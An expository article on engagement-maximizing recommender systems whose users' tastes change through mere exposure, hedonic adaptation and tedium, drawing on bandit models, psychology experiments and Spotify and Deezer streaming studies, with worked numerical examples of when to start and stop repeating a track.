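# Engagement-maximizing recommenders when exposure, adaptation and conditioning change what users like

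## Recommenders that change what their users like

A recommender system is software that picks which songs, videos, posts or products a person sees next from a catalogue too large to browse. Companies mostly build these systems from records of what people clicked, rated or played to the end, on the assumption that the records reveal existing tastes the software can cater to. A smaller body of research starts from the premise that recommendations also change tastes, through processes psychologists have studied for decades, such as familiarity, boredom and habit.

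Suppose a listener is indifferent to jazz and clearly likes pop, judging by her listening history, but her music app keeps playing her some jazz tracks. She may warm to them as they become familiar, tire of them, or end up putting jazz on every evening without caring for it much. If the company wants to maximize her listening over the coming year and her tastes are fixed, the app should play pop tomorrow morning. If her tastes can change, the best choice depends on which process is at work, how fast it runs, and how far ahead the company looks.

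### Terms

A policy is a rule that says what to show next, given what has happened so far. "Always play pop" is a policy, and so is "play jazz every fifth track until she skips three in a row". The bandit, named after the slot machine, is the simplest setting for comparing policies. *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Leqi, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard version, in which the system chooses one of K options, or arms, at each step and receives a reward for that option alone. The goal is to maximize the expected total reward over a horizon of T steps. The system gets no information about how the listener would have reacted to a track it did not play.

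For a commercial recommender the reward is usually some form of engagement, meaning observable use: clicks, ratings, watch time, session length, return visits. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, write down the ideal objective for Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, as

$$J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}R_t\right],$$

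where $R_t$ is 1 if the user comes back or stays active within a set window after recommendation $t$, and 0 otherwise. The expectation runs over the policy's choices and over the user's reactions to them. Pinterest does not optimize this sum directly, because return visits are sparse and arrive late. Its engineers train on stand-ins that show up sooner, such as whether the user goes on to save or download something in the same session.

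The discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks the weight of a reward with each further step into the future. When $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one, and when it is 0.4, about a ten-thousandth as much. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, point out that two earlier systems, one for product feeds and one for news, used these values with one recommendation per step, and so in effect planned over a short run of recommendations. A myopic policy, the extreme case, maximizes only the next reward, while a far-sighted policy maximizes the sum of present and future rewards.

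The engagement-optimal policy has the highest total expected engagement over the horizon. Welfare is how well the user's life goes, and people disagree about how to measure it. A policy is therefore welfare-optimal only under a stated standard, such as felt enjoyment or what the user approves of on reflection. These definitions don't guarantee that the engagement-optimal and welfare-optimal policies are the same.

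### Fixed tastes and moving tastes

In classical bandit theory, each arm's reward distribution never changes, so a system that has identified the best arm should play it forever. The prediction methods common in industry rest on a similar assumption. They represent each user and each item by a list of numbers and predict a rating from how well the two lists match. Dean and Morgenstern (2022) observe in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* that these methods treat the lists as static.

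Leqi and colleagues directly tested the assumption that tastes are fixed. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to read fifty comics, ten from each of five series, and rate each comic from 1 to 9. One group of 40 read the series in rotation, while another group of 38 read all ten comics from one series before starting the next. Both groups read the same comics in the same order within each series, so if tastes were fixed, each series should have received a similar average rating from both groups. The averages differed for three of the five series, even though the sessions lasted less than half an hour. The largest gap was 0.57 points, with higher ratings in the rotation group.

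The averages also combine groups with opposite preferences. For that same series, light readers of comics scored rotation about 1.5 points higher, while daily readers scored it about 0.7 points lower.

It is less clear how much this applies to the jazz listener. In the ten-in-a-row condition, each series had its own stretch of the session, so part of the difference could come from general tiredness rather than boredom with a particular cartoonist. The experiment is evidence that average ratings change, but it doesn't identify what changes them. Leqi and colleagues also chose comics because few people have strong views about them beforehand. Most people do have strong views about music, and the researchers suspect that recommendations have little effect on those tastes.

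To drop the assumption one needs a model of what changes. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, give a general form that covers most of the proposals in the literature. Write $x_t$ for the user's state at step $t$, which the platform usually cannot see, and $v_t$ for the recommendation. Then

$$\text{reward}=r(x_t,v_t),\qquad x_{t+1}=f(x_t,v_t,w_t),$$

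where $w_t$ stands for chance and outside events. The state may hold tastes, boredom, expectations or the strength of a habit. Fixed tastes are the special case in which $f$ simply returns $x_t$.

The app can influence the listener's preferences only because $v_t$ appears inside $f$. If her mood drifts with the seasons whatever she hears, the app has to track the changes but has no influence over them. Dean and colleagues likewise set aside models in which only the platform's estimate of the user changes. Such models can contain feedback loops, since the platform learns only from what it chose to show, but the user's preferences stay the same.

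Their own toy example concerns boredom. The state $x_t$ is a viewer's attention span, and the recommendation is a video of quality $v_t$. At each step attention halves and the new video's quality is added, so $x_{t+1}=0.5x_t+v_t$, while watch time is $v_t x_t$. If every video has quality 1, attention settles at 2 and watch time at 2 per video. If quality is cut to 0.5, attention settles at 1 and watch time falls to 0.5, a quarter of what it was. A designer who assumed that attention span was fixed would have expected watch time to fall only by half.

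Much of the bandit literature gives every arm its own separate state, for instance how often or how recently the system has played it. That is too narrow for tastes. As *Influential Bandits* (2025) notes, engaging with one film can lower a person's interest in similar films or raise it in related ones. Choi, Sattar and colleagues (2025), in *Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics*, allow for this with a shared hidden state that evolves linearly, $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bv_t+w_t$, and a reward $v_t^{\top}Cx_t$ plus noise. Start the state at zero, substitute the first equation into the second repeatedly, and the expected reward for a sequence chosen in advance becomes

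$$\sum_{s\ge 1} v_t^{\top}\,(CA^{s-1}B)\,v_{t-s}.$$

Each term pairs today's recommendation with one made $s$ steps ago, and the matrix in the middle measures how much the older one helps or hurts the newer. Choi and colleagues assume the system is stable, so these influences fade geometrically with time.

Even with all three matrices known, finding the best sequence exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it in polynomial time for every case. When the matrices are unknown, the system must also learn them from scattered rewards. Theorists measure its performance by regret, the shortfall in reward against the best sequence fixed in advance. Choi and colleagues devised a method whose regret grows like $T^{2/3}$, where $T$ is the number of recommendations. Hwang, Choi and colleagues (2026) reduced this to $\sqrt{T}$ in *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear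 Dynamics*. Over a million recommendations, ignoring constants and logarithms, that lowers the lost reward from 10,000 units to 1,000.

### The vector model and its method

These bandit models say little about psychology; the matrix $A$ could stand for anything. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, work from the other end and ask which updates the experimental record supports. Their user is a preference vector $\pi_t$, a list of $d$ numbers, and each item is a fixed vector $v$ of the same length. The user's rating is the inner product of the two plus random noise:

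$$r(\pi_t,v)=\langle \pi_t,v\rangle+\varepsilon_t.$$

An inner product is the sum of the products of matching entries. Suppose the first entry stands for jazz and the second for pop, and a listener starts at (0, 0.8). Her rating is 0, meaning indifference, for a pure jazz track (1, 0) and 0.64 for a jazzy pop ballad (0.6, 0.8). If some months of jazz move her to (0.5, 0.8), the ratings rise to 0.5 and 0.94. The ballad's rating rises even if the app has never played it, because it shares a feature with the tracks that changed her taste.

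The change in taste from one step to the next is $\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t=f(\text{history})$, where the history contains all past items and preferences. For a user with fixed tastes, $f$ is zero. Although $f$ can depend on the whole history, the rule is equivalent to a state update if the state includes whatever the user remembers. Dean and colleagues rewrite one of the rules this way by adding a memory variable.

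Curmei and colleagues then propose a method in four steps. The modeller states a psychological effect and reviews the evidence for it, formalizes it as a rule $f$, derives predictions from the rule by proof or simulation, and tests those predictions on data from a working recommender. In their running example, Alice does not like sports, but her feed keeps showing them to her. Under mere exposure, the rise in liking that comes from repeated contact, she comes to like sports more. Under operant conditioning, where consequences strengthen or weaken a behaviour, her reaction depends on whether the clips are better or worse than she expected. Under hedonic adaptation, she drifts back to her baseline whatever the feed contains. Because these effects give different predictions for the same user and feed, the claim that "preferences change" is not testable until the modeller specifies how they change.

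For the third step they simulated users. They drew item vectors and the user's initial preferences at random from the same bell-shaped distribution, and the recommender estimated the preferences from the ratings it received. It then followed one of several rules: choose at random, always choose the same item, always choose the item with the highest predicted rating, or use softmax, which chooses at random but favours items with high predicted ratings. They repeated the runs with a recommender that was given the true preferences, and the patterns stayed much the same, so estimation error does not explain the patterns.

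Simulations of this kind can reveal a flawed model early. Curmei and colleagues criticize an earlier model of preference amplification because it lets interest in a topic grow without limit, which no real person's interest does. In their own three models, preferences stay bounded. Simulations can also reveal flawed metrics. When tastes are fixed, softmax gives the best possible trade-off between average rating and variety. But when tastes followed exposure, a recommender that showed only items in the direction the user's tastes had just moved achieved higher average ratings and more variety than softmax. It did so by shifting the user's tastes, and a dashboard tracking ratings and variety would have shown an improvement.

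They acknowledge that they did not carry out the fourth step, the test on data, and they do not claim that their models would fit a real platform's records. Since then, *Discovery Dynamics* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2022) and *Ex2Vec* (2023) have studied one of the three effects, mere exposure, in music-streaming data.

The model makes two important simplifications. It assumes users already have preferences about content they have never encountered, so it can't represent how new tastes form. More seriously, it treats exposure and consumption as the same thing. If the listener skips a jazz track after two seconds, her preference vector moves exactly as far as if she had heard the whole track. But a recommender controls only exposure, and users have some control over what they consume. If only consumption changes tastes, users can resist being changed by skipping what they dislike, which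 the model doesn't account for. This omission is probably less serious for background music, which tends to play through, than for a page of thumbnails.

### One step ahead or many

If a user's tastes are fixed and known, and she stays whatever happens, what the app plays today doesn't affect how much she will listen tomorrow. Picking the best track each time then also maximizes total listening, so myopic and far-sighted policies agree. (A system still learning her tastes has a reason to experiment, but only for the information.) When recommendations change her tastes, each track affects both how much she listens now and how much she will listen later. A myopic learner optimizes only for current listening. It will never play her jazz if another track would get more listening today, even if she might love jazz by spring, and it will play her favourite song until she is sick of it. A far-sighted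 learner may introduce the jazz early and play the favourite song less often. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a problem with this approach, which is that training over a long horizon creates an incentive to make users easier to satisfy by shifting their preferences.

The gap can be large. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025) gives an example, although there the gap arises because users leave, not because their tastes change. Half the users like category A with probability 0.95 and category B with probability 0.79. For the other half, the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.81. Users quit as soon as they dislike a recommendation. The myopic policy always shows B, which is more likely to be liked on the next recommendation, and yields 4.01 liked items per user on average. Always showing A loses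 most of the second group immediately but keeps the first group for a long time, and yields 9.55 on average.

Changing tastes do not guarantee such a gap, however. Dean and Morgenstern study users who drift towards content they like and away from content they dislike. In their model, repeatedly recommending any single item that a user already slightly likes draws her tastes all the way to it. The total loss relative to a perfect score stays below a constant however long the horizon, so planning ahead adds almost nothing.

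Maystre and colleagues found at Spotify that the podcasts people are most likely to try once are often not the ones they stick with. They built a recommender that predicts lasting listening habits. In one randomized comparison over 60 days, it raised the listening time attributable to recommendations by 81% for the users affected. This is strong evidence that recommending for immediate engagement produces less total engagement than it could, but weaker evidence about changing tastes, since a system can achieve the same gain by finding shows that suit listeners' existing tastes.

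## Mere exposure and liking that grows with repetition

The listener might come to like jazz simply because she keeps hearing it. Psychologists call this mere exposure. Zajonc (1968) gave the idea its standard form in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*. He hypothesized that repeated exposure to a stimulus is enough to improve a person's attitude toward it. He defined an exposure as any condition that "just makes the given stimulus accessible to the individual's perception".

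The word "mere" excludes other causes of increased liking. If she reads that the drummer improvised the whole piece and admires it more, she has learned a fact about it. If the app plays jazz during dinners she enjoys, she may come to associate the music with that pleasure, which is reward learning. If her friends rave about it, she may be conforming. Despite its name, *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, a 2025 paper, is about a different effect, in which opinions and voting preferences shift further as people see more online content with the same bias. Such content can persuade people through the claims it makes.

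These routes are hard to separate outside a laboratory. Zajonc began with a newspaper story about a student who attended a class at Oregon State University inside a large black bag. His twenty classmates went from hostility to curiosity to friendliness. There was no comparison group, and the classmates could influence one another, though Curmei and colleagues call this a classical experiment. Zajonc faulted early studies of music on similar grounds, because students often gave their opinions aloud and the instructor had often already announced his own.

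### Zajonc's experiments and the later average

Zajonc first looked at language. He asked 100 students which word in each of 154 pairs of opposites had the more favourable meaning. In all but 28 pairs, the word most students chose was also the more common one in print. Correlations like this don't show which is the cause. He noted that people may like roses because so many grow, or may grow so many because they like them.

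The experiments settled the direction of causation by controlling the number of exposures. In the first, 72 people saw invented "Turkish" words on cards for about two seconds at a time and pronounced them. Two words appeared 25 times, two 10 times, and so on down to two that never appeared. The participants then guessed how good each word's meaning was, on a scale from 0 (bad) to 6 (good). Zajonc varied which words got which frequency from person to person, so a pleasant-sounding word could not produce the result by itself. Practice at pronouncing the words could still have produced it, so the second experiment used Chinese-like characters that nobody had to say. The third used yearbook photographs of male students.

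| Material | What participants judged | Never shown | Shown 25 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented words | Guessed meaning, bad to good | 2.56 | 3.61 |
| Chinese-like characters | Guessed meaning, bad to good | 2.67 | 3.78 |
| Photographs | How much they might like the man | 2.79 | 3.61 |

Twenty-five exposures raised ratings by about one point on a seven-point scale. Only the experiment with photographs measured liking directly, and it found the effect for 9 of the 12 faces. Ratings for all three kinds of material started just below the midpoint of 3, so the experiments didn't test how repeated exposure affects things people strongly dislike.

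Ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from one exposure to two adds about as much as going from ten to twenty. This explains why two other researchers found no effect for ordinary English words, since ten more exposures add very little when someone has already seen a word a thousand times.

In *Exposure and Affect*, Bornstein (1989) pooled the studies of the following twenty years. The average correlation between exposure and liking was 0.26, so exposure accounted for about 7% of the variation in ratings. The effect depended on the type and complexity of the material, the order and length of the exposures, the participants' age, the delay before rating, and whether people recognised what they had seen. Because the average covers such different conditions, it is a poor guide to the size of the effect in any particular app.

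### Why repetition might produce liking

Zajonc's explanation was that new things make people wary. If nothing bad follows the first encounter, the second causes less alarm, and the attitude improves. If this is right, arousal should fall with repetition. He tested this by measuring skin conductance, which rises with arousal, while people watched nonsense words. Reactions to a word levelled off after seven or eight showings. General calming over the session can't explain this, because a word that appeared only once still caused a strong reaction on the 67th trial. The explanation is less convincing for liking, because losing one's fear of something should leave one indifferent to it, yet the average ratings in the table end above the midpoint.

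Most later work instead explains the effect by ease of processing, or fluency. People process a familiar shape with less effort, and in one version of the theory they mistake that ease for liking. Yoshimoto, Imai and colleagues measured pupil size, which increases with mental effort, while people viewed patterns they could not consciously identify (*Pupil Response and the Subliminal Mere Exposure Effect*, 2014). Pupils were smaller on average when the exposure effect later appeared, as a fluency account predicts.

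If people mistake ease for liking, they should correct for it once they know why the item feels easy, so recognizing the item should weaken the effect. If ease is itself pleasant, recognition need not matter. *An Examination of Different Explanations for the Mere Exposure Effect* (Fang, Singh and Ahluwalia, 2007) compared these explanations in two studies with banner advertisements. The results counted against the first and supported the second.

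Studies disagree about how awareness changes the mere exposure effect. In Bornstein's review, the effect was larger for things people had not consciously perceived. But Fox and Burns, in *The mere exposure effect for stimuli presented below recognition threshold*, found no effect for unrecognised items in three experiments. de Zilva, Vu and colleagues (2013), in *Exposure Is Not Enough*, ran a much larger test with 1,005 students. They showed meaningless outlines for a second at a time, up to twenty times each, and hid half of them from awareness by flashing patterns to the other eye. Repetition slightly increased liking for the visible outlines (a standardized effect of 0.17) and had essentially no effect on liking for the hidden ones (0.02). The difference between the two conditions was not statistically reliable, so this result alone is weak evidence, but in a second experiment with faces,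 liking again rose only for the faces people had consciously seen. The dispute matters less for recommenders, because their users can usually see the thumbnails and hear the tracks.

No theory of the mere exposure effect is generally accepted. Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, estimated 268 curves from 81 articles and concluded that no existing model fitted them adequately.

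### Where the effect weakens or fails

Initial dislike is the most important limit on mere exposure for a recommender trying to change someone's mind. Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015), in *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, had forty people smell six odours and a blank pen in six sessions at least a day apart. All of them became more familiar. Lilac, shampoo and the blank pen also became more pleasant, and leather showed a weak trend in the same direction. Cheese and faeces did not become more pleasant, and neither did strawberry, the best-liked smell at the start, even though its rating still had room to rise.

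Smell may be a special case, since a foul odour can signal danger. Delplanque and colleagues cite other experiments in which exposure reduced people's dislike of caged snakes and angry faces, and one in which it made unpleasant words more unpleasant. The effect of exposure therefore seems to depend on the kind of material people dislike. Nobody has shown that Alice's dislike of sports clips would respond to exposure as a fear of snakes does, rather than as disgust at faeces does.

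Repetition increases liking less for simple material. In *The Mere Exposure Effect in the Domain of Haptics*, a 2012 study of objects that people explored by touch, liking rose with familiarity for complex objects but not for simple ones. The effect does not always appear even with faces, a standard choice for these experiments. In *Prior brief meditation reduces distractor inhibition during cognitive interference* (2024), two groups that had just meditated rated previously shown faces 0.32 and 0.38 points higher than new ones. The control group, the closest to an ordinary replication, rated old and new faces almost identically (4.27 and 4.30). The groups were small, so this result is only a reason for caution about the effect's reliability.

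### Products, candidates and songs

In the experiment closest to a recommendation feed, Hekkert, Thurgood and Whitfield (2013, *The mere exposure effect for consumer products*) showed people pictures of plausible but invented products, which nobody could have seen before, and controlled how often they saw them. Attractiveness ratings rose linearly with exposure. Curmei and colleagues put the rise at about 0.2 points per exposure on a seven-point scale, but only 0.03 when the context drew attention to the product's appearance. Hekkert and colleagues attribute the difference to more deliberate processing when people attend to a design. If music works the same way, jazz playing in the background would change a listener's taste faster than a playlist labelled "Learn to love jazz".

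Exposure can also affect choices. *Headlines win elections* (2023) reports that exposure to made-up news media changed how people voted. The experimenters used 40 presentations because real candidates probably appear in the news more often than the ten or so times that usually produce a reliable effect. Earlier work had found the smallest effects at 40, so this was a demanding test. But news can also convey information about a candidate, so repetition may not account for the whole change.

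Marketplace correlations are even weaker evidence. In *BRAND*, a 2024 database of consumer ratings, familiarity with a brand and liking for it correlate at 0.73, but people also seek out brands they already like.

Sguerra and colleagues analyzed streaming logs from 125,000 users and 124 newly released songs, treating a play of at least 30 seconds as a sign of interest. The share of such plays rose at first, and their fitted curve peaks at the twelfth exposure. Their coefficients imply only a small rise, from about 78.9% at the second exposure to 79.5% at the peak, but the curve fits imperfectly, so the true rise may be larger. Classic rock albums, which most users presumably knew already, showed no early rise, as one would expect if the effect needs novelty.

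These users were also mostly fans, because the sample included only people who had heard the same song forty times in two months and left out anyone who disliked it and stopped playing it. Since users largely chose what to replay, the logs can't show whether repetition made people like a song more or whether they repeated it because they were growing to like it.

### The linear rule

Curmei and colleagues turn mere exposure into an update for the preference vector:

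$$\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t=\gamma\,(v_t-\pi_t),\qquad 0\le\gamma\le 1.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the strength of the exposure effect, not the discount factor, which is also written $\gamma$. At each step, the user's preferences move a fraction $\gamma$ of the way towards the item shown.

Take the listener at (0, 0.8), indifferent to jazz and fond of pop, and set $\gamma$ to 0.1. The app plays the pure jazz track (1, 0) four times:

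$$(0,\,0.8)\to(0.10,\,0.72)\to(0.19,\,0.65)\to(0.27,\,0.58)\to(0.34,\,0.52).$$

In the pair (0, 1), the first number is her expected rating for pure jazz and the second is her expected rating for pure pop. Each play closes a tenth of the remaining distance, so the steps get smaller. After the sixth play she prefers jazz.

Her liking for pop has meanwhile fallen from 0.8 to about 0.43, although she has heard nothing to put her off it. Zajonc's account of mere exposure includes no such loss. This loss occurs because moving towards (1, 0) means moving away from (0, 1). Seventeen plays of the jazzy pop ballad at (0.6, 0.8) would instead bring her to about (0.5, 0.8), without reducing her liking for pop. The rule also assumes that liking spreads to similar items, which Zajonc left as an open question. Later experiments found that liking can spread, sometimes even to dissimilar items, which makes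 the predicted loss look more doubtful.

Engineers call this formula an exponentially weighted moving average. Curmei and colleagues point out that an earlier model of music listening used an equivalent update without any psychological argument. The psychology does suggest using a larger $\gamma$ when someone is listening in the background.

In their two-dimensional simulations, Curmei and colleagues gave the recommender a thousand random items and set $\gamma$ to 0.1. When it chose uniformly at random, preferences ended up in a cloud around the origin, where the user is indifferent to everything, because the items pointed in all directions and their pulls cancelled out. Ignoring the simulation's extra noise, the spread of a user's preferences settles at $\sqrt{\gamma/(2-\gamma)}$ times the spread of the items, or about 23%. A real catalogue may not balance around zero. If it leans towards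 pop, random recommendation would pull everyone towards pop, so choosing at random isn't a neutral policy under this rule.

A recommender that always showed the same item moved preferences all the way to that item. So did the greedy recommender, which always chose the item with the highest predicted rating, because showing an item made it more likely to be chosen again. If the catalogue held only the pure jazz track, the pure pop track and the ballad, a greedy app given the listener's exact tastes would play pop forever and move her to (0, 1), while an app that always played jazz would move her to (1, 0). She would end up giving the chosen track a rating of 1 in both cases, but her rating would start at 0.8 with the greedy app and at zero with the jazz app.

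Softmax kept preferences moving around the space of items. The more strongly it favoured high ratings, the further preferences stayed from the origin and the higher the average rating was. A stronger exposure effect raised the average further. Curmei and colleagues draw a testable prediction from these runs, that ratings should stay fairly constant over time even as the content changes.

The rule's most obvious fault is that it ignores what the user thinks of the item. Suppose Alice starts at −1 on sports and her feed shows her clips at +1. The first clip raises her liking by 0.2, twice as much as it would for someone indifferent, and by the seventh she likes sports. Under this rule, the more she dislikes something, the faster her liking for it grows. In Delplanque and colleagues' experiment, repeated exposure increased liking for neutral and mildly pleasant smells but not for foul ones.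 In Dean and Morgenstern's model, the clips would make Alice dislike sports even more.

The model also leaves out boredom. If the app played the listener the same jazz track a thousand times, her rating would climb towards 1 and stay there, whereas in Montoya and colleagues' analysis, liking typically starts to fall after enough repetitions.

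## The inverted U and the best number of repetitions

Daniel Berlyne, a psychologist who studied what makes art and music pleasing, argued in 1970 that repetition does two things at once. It makes a new piece less strange, which raises liking, and it makes the piece more tedious, which lowers liking. In symbols, for a listener who has already heard a song $n$ times,

$$\text{liking}(n)=L_0+F(n)-D(n),$$

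where $L_0$ is her liking at the first hearing, $F$ is the gain from familiarity and $D$ is the loss from tedium. If most of the gain comes early and most of the tedium comes late, liking rises to a peak and then falls, a curve psychologists call an inverted U. The peak comes where one more hearing adds as much tedium as familiarity.

On this account, liking for a complex piece should peak later than liking for a jingle, because the piece takes longer to get to know. A song the listener already knows has little familiarity left to gain, so her liking may fall from the first time the app plays it. If tedium fades during pauses, spreading the plays out should delay the peak. Berlyne also applied the curve to complexity itself, expecting people to prefer music that is neither too simple nor too hard to follow.

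### What the reviews support

Montoya and colleagues fitted quadratic curves to earlier experiments and found, overall, a positive slope and a negative squared term, which is the inverted U. The pattern held for visual material, but Sguerra and colleagues point out that the curve for sounds was U-shaped, with liking falling first and recovering later. This makes the inverted U harder to apply to a music app.

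In *Back to the inverted-U for music preference*, Chmiel and Schubert (2017) judged 50 of 57 music studies from the previous 115 years compatible with the inverted U, five mixed and two incompatible. The count of 50 is weak evidence that liking peaks, because they counted a study as compatible even if its results matched only a segment of the curve. Liking that only rises is compatible, because the study may have stopped before the peak, and liking that only falls is compatible, because the listeners may have started beyond it. Among simple shapes, little except a flat line or a U would count against the theory. A steady rise could also come from mere exposure without any tedium. The count gives almost no information about where a peak would be. A stronger test would be to predict the peak in advance and then try to move it.

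Liking for some music may never rise with repetition. In *Emptying rooms*, Chmiel and Schubert describe a few studies of extreme music in which ratings stayed near the minimum despite further exposure.

The result can also depend on what researchers ask people to rate. In *Berlyne Revisited*, 77 women without musical training rated 92 short excerpts for beauty, pleasantness or liking. After the analysis controlled for familiarity, beauty ratings followed an inverted U as complexity increased, but pleasantness ratings fell and liking ratings rose.

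### Attention and spacing

*Liking and Memory for Musical Stimuli as a Function of Exposure* (Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner, 2004) reports the clearest experimental peak in liking. Forty students heard 15-second excerpts of orchestral music 2, 8 or 32 times in one session. Half had to name the lead instrument each time, so they listened closely. The others heard the music quietly in one ear while they followed a story in the other. Among the close listeners, liking rose up to eight hearings, but by 32 it had fallen back to the level for excerpts they had never heard. Among the distracted listeners, liking was still rising at 32 hearings.

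The researchers repeated the experiment with simpler material. When close listeners counted the notes in bare piano sequences, their liking barely changed over 64 hearings. Liking for similar sequences played on six instruments rose slightly, peaked at four hearings, and then declined. The rise and fall were larger for richer material. The later peak for orchestral music also fits Berlyne's account, but the comparison is rough because the experiments tested different numbers of hearings.

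*Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity* (Madison and Schiölde, 2017) found no peak in liking. Fifteen adults listened to 40 unfamiliar instrumental excerpts about once a day for four weeks, mostly at home or in the car while doing something else. They rated each excerpt at the 1st, 10th, 19th and 28th hearing. Average liking rose throughout, by about as much for the simplest music as for the most complex. Four people showed a slight decline towards the end, almost entirely for the simpler excerpts, but none of the declines was statistically reliable. Madison and Schiölde argue that earlier studies found declines mainly because they used artificial sounds or repeated the music within a single session.

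The daily listeners were mostly distracted, so the day's rest between hearings may not be what prevented tedium. Szpunar and colleagues' distracted students showed no decline either, even with all 32 hearings in one session. The daily study also had no excerpts that people heard only occasionally, so a general drift in how they used the scale could account for some of the rise. Together, the two experiments suggest that close attention combined with crowded repetition reduces liking, but they don't show how much each contributes.

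### Streaming data and the listeners who leave

Sguerra and colleagues' fitted curve of interest in new albums on Deezer, a music-streaming service, peaks at the twelfth exposure and drops to about 75% by the fortieth. Interest among listeners aged 21 or under started lower, rose more steeply and fell faster than among older listeners. Even songs on the same Adele album peaked after different numbers of exposures. Interest in the classic rock albums declined steadily, as Berlyne's account predicts.

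Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability*, found a similar peak, at around ten plays, in a broader Deezer sample of about 40,600 users and 12,500 tracks. People were also especially likely to keep listening when they returned to a song about 24 hours after last playing it, though a daily commute could explain this as easily as tedium wearing off between plays.

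People who dislike a song tend to stop playing it, and this alone can create a rising curve. Suppose half of all listeners play a song through 90% of the time, the other half play it through 50% of the time, and anyone who skips it never returns. Even if nobody's liking changes, the share of completed plays rises from 70% at the first exposure to 76% at the second and 81% at the third, because the listeners who like the song less leave faster.

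The study of new albums avoids this problem because its listeners, mostly fans, all reached forty exposures and so appear at every point on the curve. In the 2025 study, the group changes as listeners leave, which may explain part of the early rise. Departures can't easily explain the later fall, since losing the least interested listeners should raise the average. But the researchers dropped cases in which someone repeated a track more than 57 times, which could exaggerate the fall because the listeners remaining at the highest counts were all close to stopping.

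In the data behind *Ex2Vec*, the 2023 Deezer model, the pattern of interest over repeated plays differs with how long people kept listening. The researchers grouped listening histories by their total number of exposures. At first exposure, every group played about 62% of songs nearly to the end. That share declined from the start in the group with 5 to 16 exposures. In the groups with longer histories it rose before falling, and it rose highest where people listened most. Deciding whether an app should play a song a sixth time requires an estimate of how that play would affect a listener who is losing interest. Assigning extra plays at random would provide one, but the long histories can't, because they come from people who kept wanting to hear the song.

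### How Ex2Vec represents interest

Ex2Vec places each user and each song at a point in an abstract space. The distance between them stands for how unfamiliar the song is to that user. Each play brings the song closer, and the effect fades with time:

$$d(t)=\max\Big(d_0-\lambda\sum_j (t-t_j+c)^{-1/2},\;0\Big),\qquad \text{interest}=\alpha d+\beta d^2+k.$$

Here $d_0$ is the starting distance, $t_j$ is the time of an earlier play, $\lambda$ sets how much each play counts for this user, and $c$ keeps a very recent play from counting infinitely. The constant $k$ includes adjustments for the user and the song. When $\alpha$ is positive and $\beta$ negative, interest peaks at the distance $-\alpha/(2\beta)$. If a song starts farther away than that, interest in it rises as repetition brings it to that distance and falls if it comes closer. If a song starts nearer, interest in it only falls, as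 it did for the classic rock albums.

Leaving $c$ aside, a play four days ago counts half as much as one yesterday. A pause therefore restores interest in an overplayed song but reduces interest in one the listener was just getting to know. Under the linear rule, learning to like jazz made the listener like pop less, which is implausible. Ex2Vec avoids this because playing a song changes only her distance to that song. The drawback is that hearing one jazz track doesn't make the next one any more familiar.

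The researchers tested whether Ex2Vec could predict if a user would play more than 80% of a song at a given exposure, using user-song pairs kept out of training. It scored 64.3% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Assuming that users would do what they did last time scored 59.9%. The improvement is real but modest, and because Ex2Vec differs from its competitors in several ways, we can't tell from the score how much the curved interest function contributes.

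### When to start and when to stop

Suppose the listener's engagement with a jazz track after $n$ earlier plays equals her liking for it, $2+0.6n-0.05n^2$, while her engagement with a pop track is always 3. Each jazz play replaces one pop play.

| Earlier plays | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz track | 2 | 2.55 | 3 | 3.35 | 3.6 | 3.75 | 3.8 | 3.75 | 3.6 | 3.35 | 3 |
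| Difference from pop | −1 | −0.45 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0 |

A myopic recommender compares 2 for the jazz track with 3 for pop and plays pop. The comparison is the same next time, so it never plays the jazz track. Compared with playing pop, a far-sighted recommender loses 1.45 on the first two plays of the jazz track, breaks even on the third and gains 4.2 over the next seven, for a net gain of 2.75. It stops at $n=10$, where the jazz track is again worth no more than pop. Stopping right after the peak play at $n=6$ would lose 1.7 of that gain, because the next three plays still beat pop.

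The two policies differ only in whether they start recommending the track. If a friend played it to her three times, the myopic recommender would then recommend it at 3.35 and also stop at $n=10$.

The running total turns positive only on the sixth play, so the app shouldn't start if she is likely to cancel before then. It also shouldn't start if the company's discount factor is below about 0.82, because the discounted later gains would not outweigh the early loss.

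The app also has to estimate which curve she is on. Suppose her liking might instead stay at 2 forever, and the app can detect this after two plays. A failed attempt then loses 2, so trying is worthwhile only if there is more than about a 42% chance that she will warm to the track.

The stopping point depends less on the alternative than it may seem. If the app replaced pop with an endless supply of new songs that all followed the jazz curve, it would still do best by playing each one ten times, averaging 3.275 per play.

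### Letting tedium fade

The formula treats ten plays in one evening and ten plays over a month as the same thing. To separate them, leave the familiarity gain at $0.6n$ but let tedium $D_n$ shrink by a tenth in the pause before each new play:

$$D_{n+1}=0.9\,\big(D_n+0.05(2n+1)\big),\qquad D_0=0.$$

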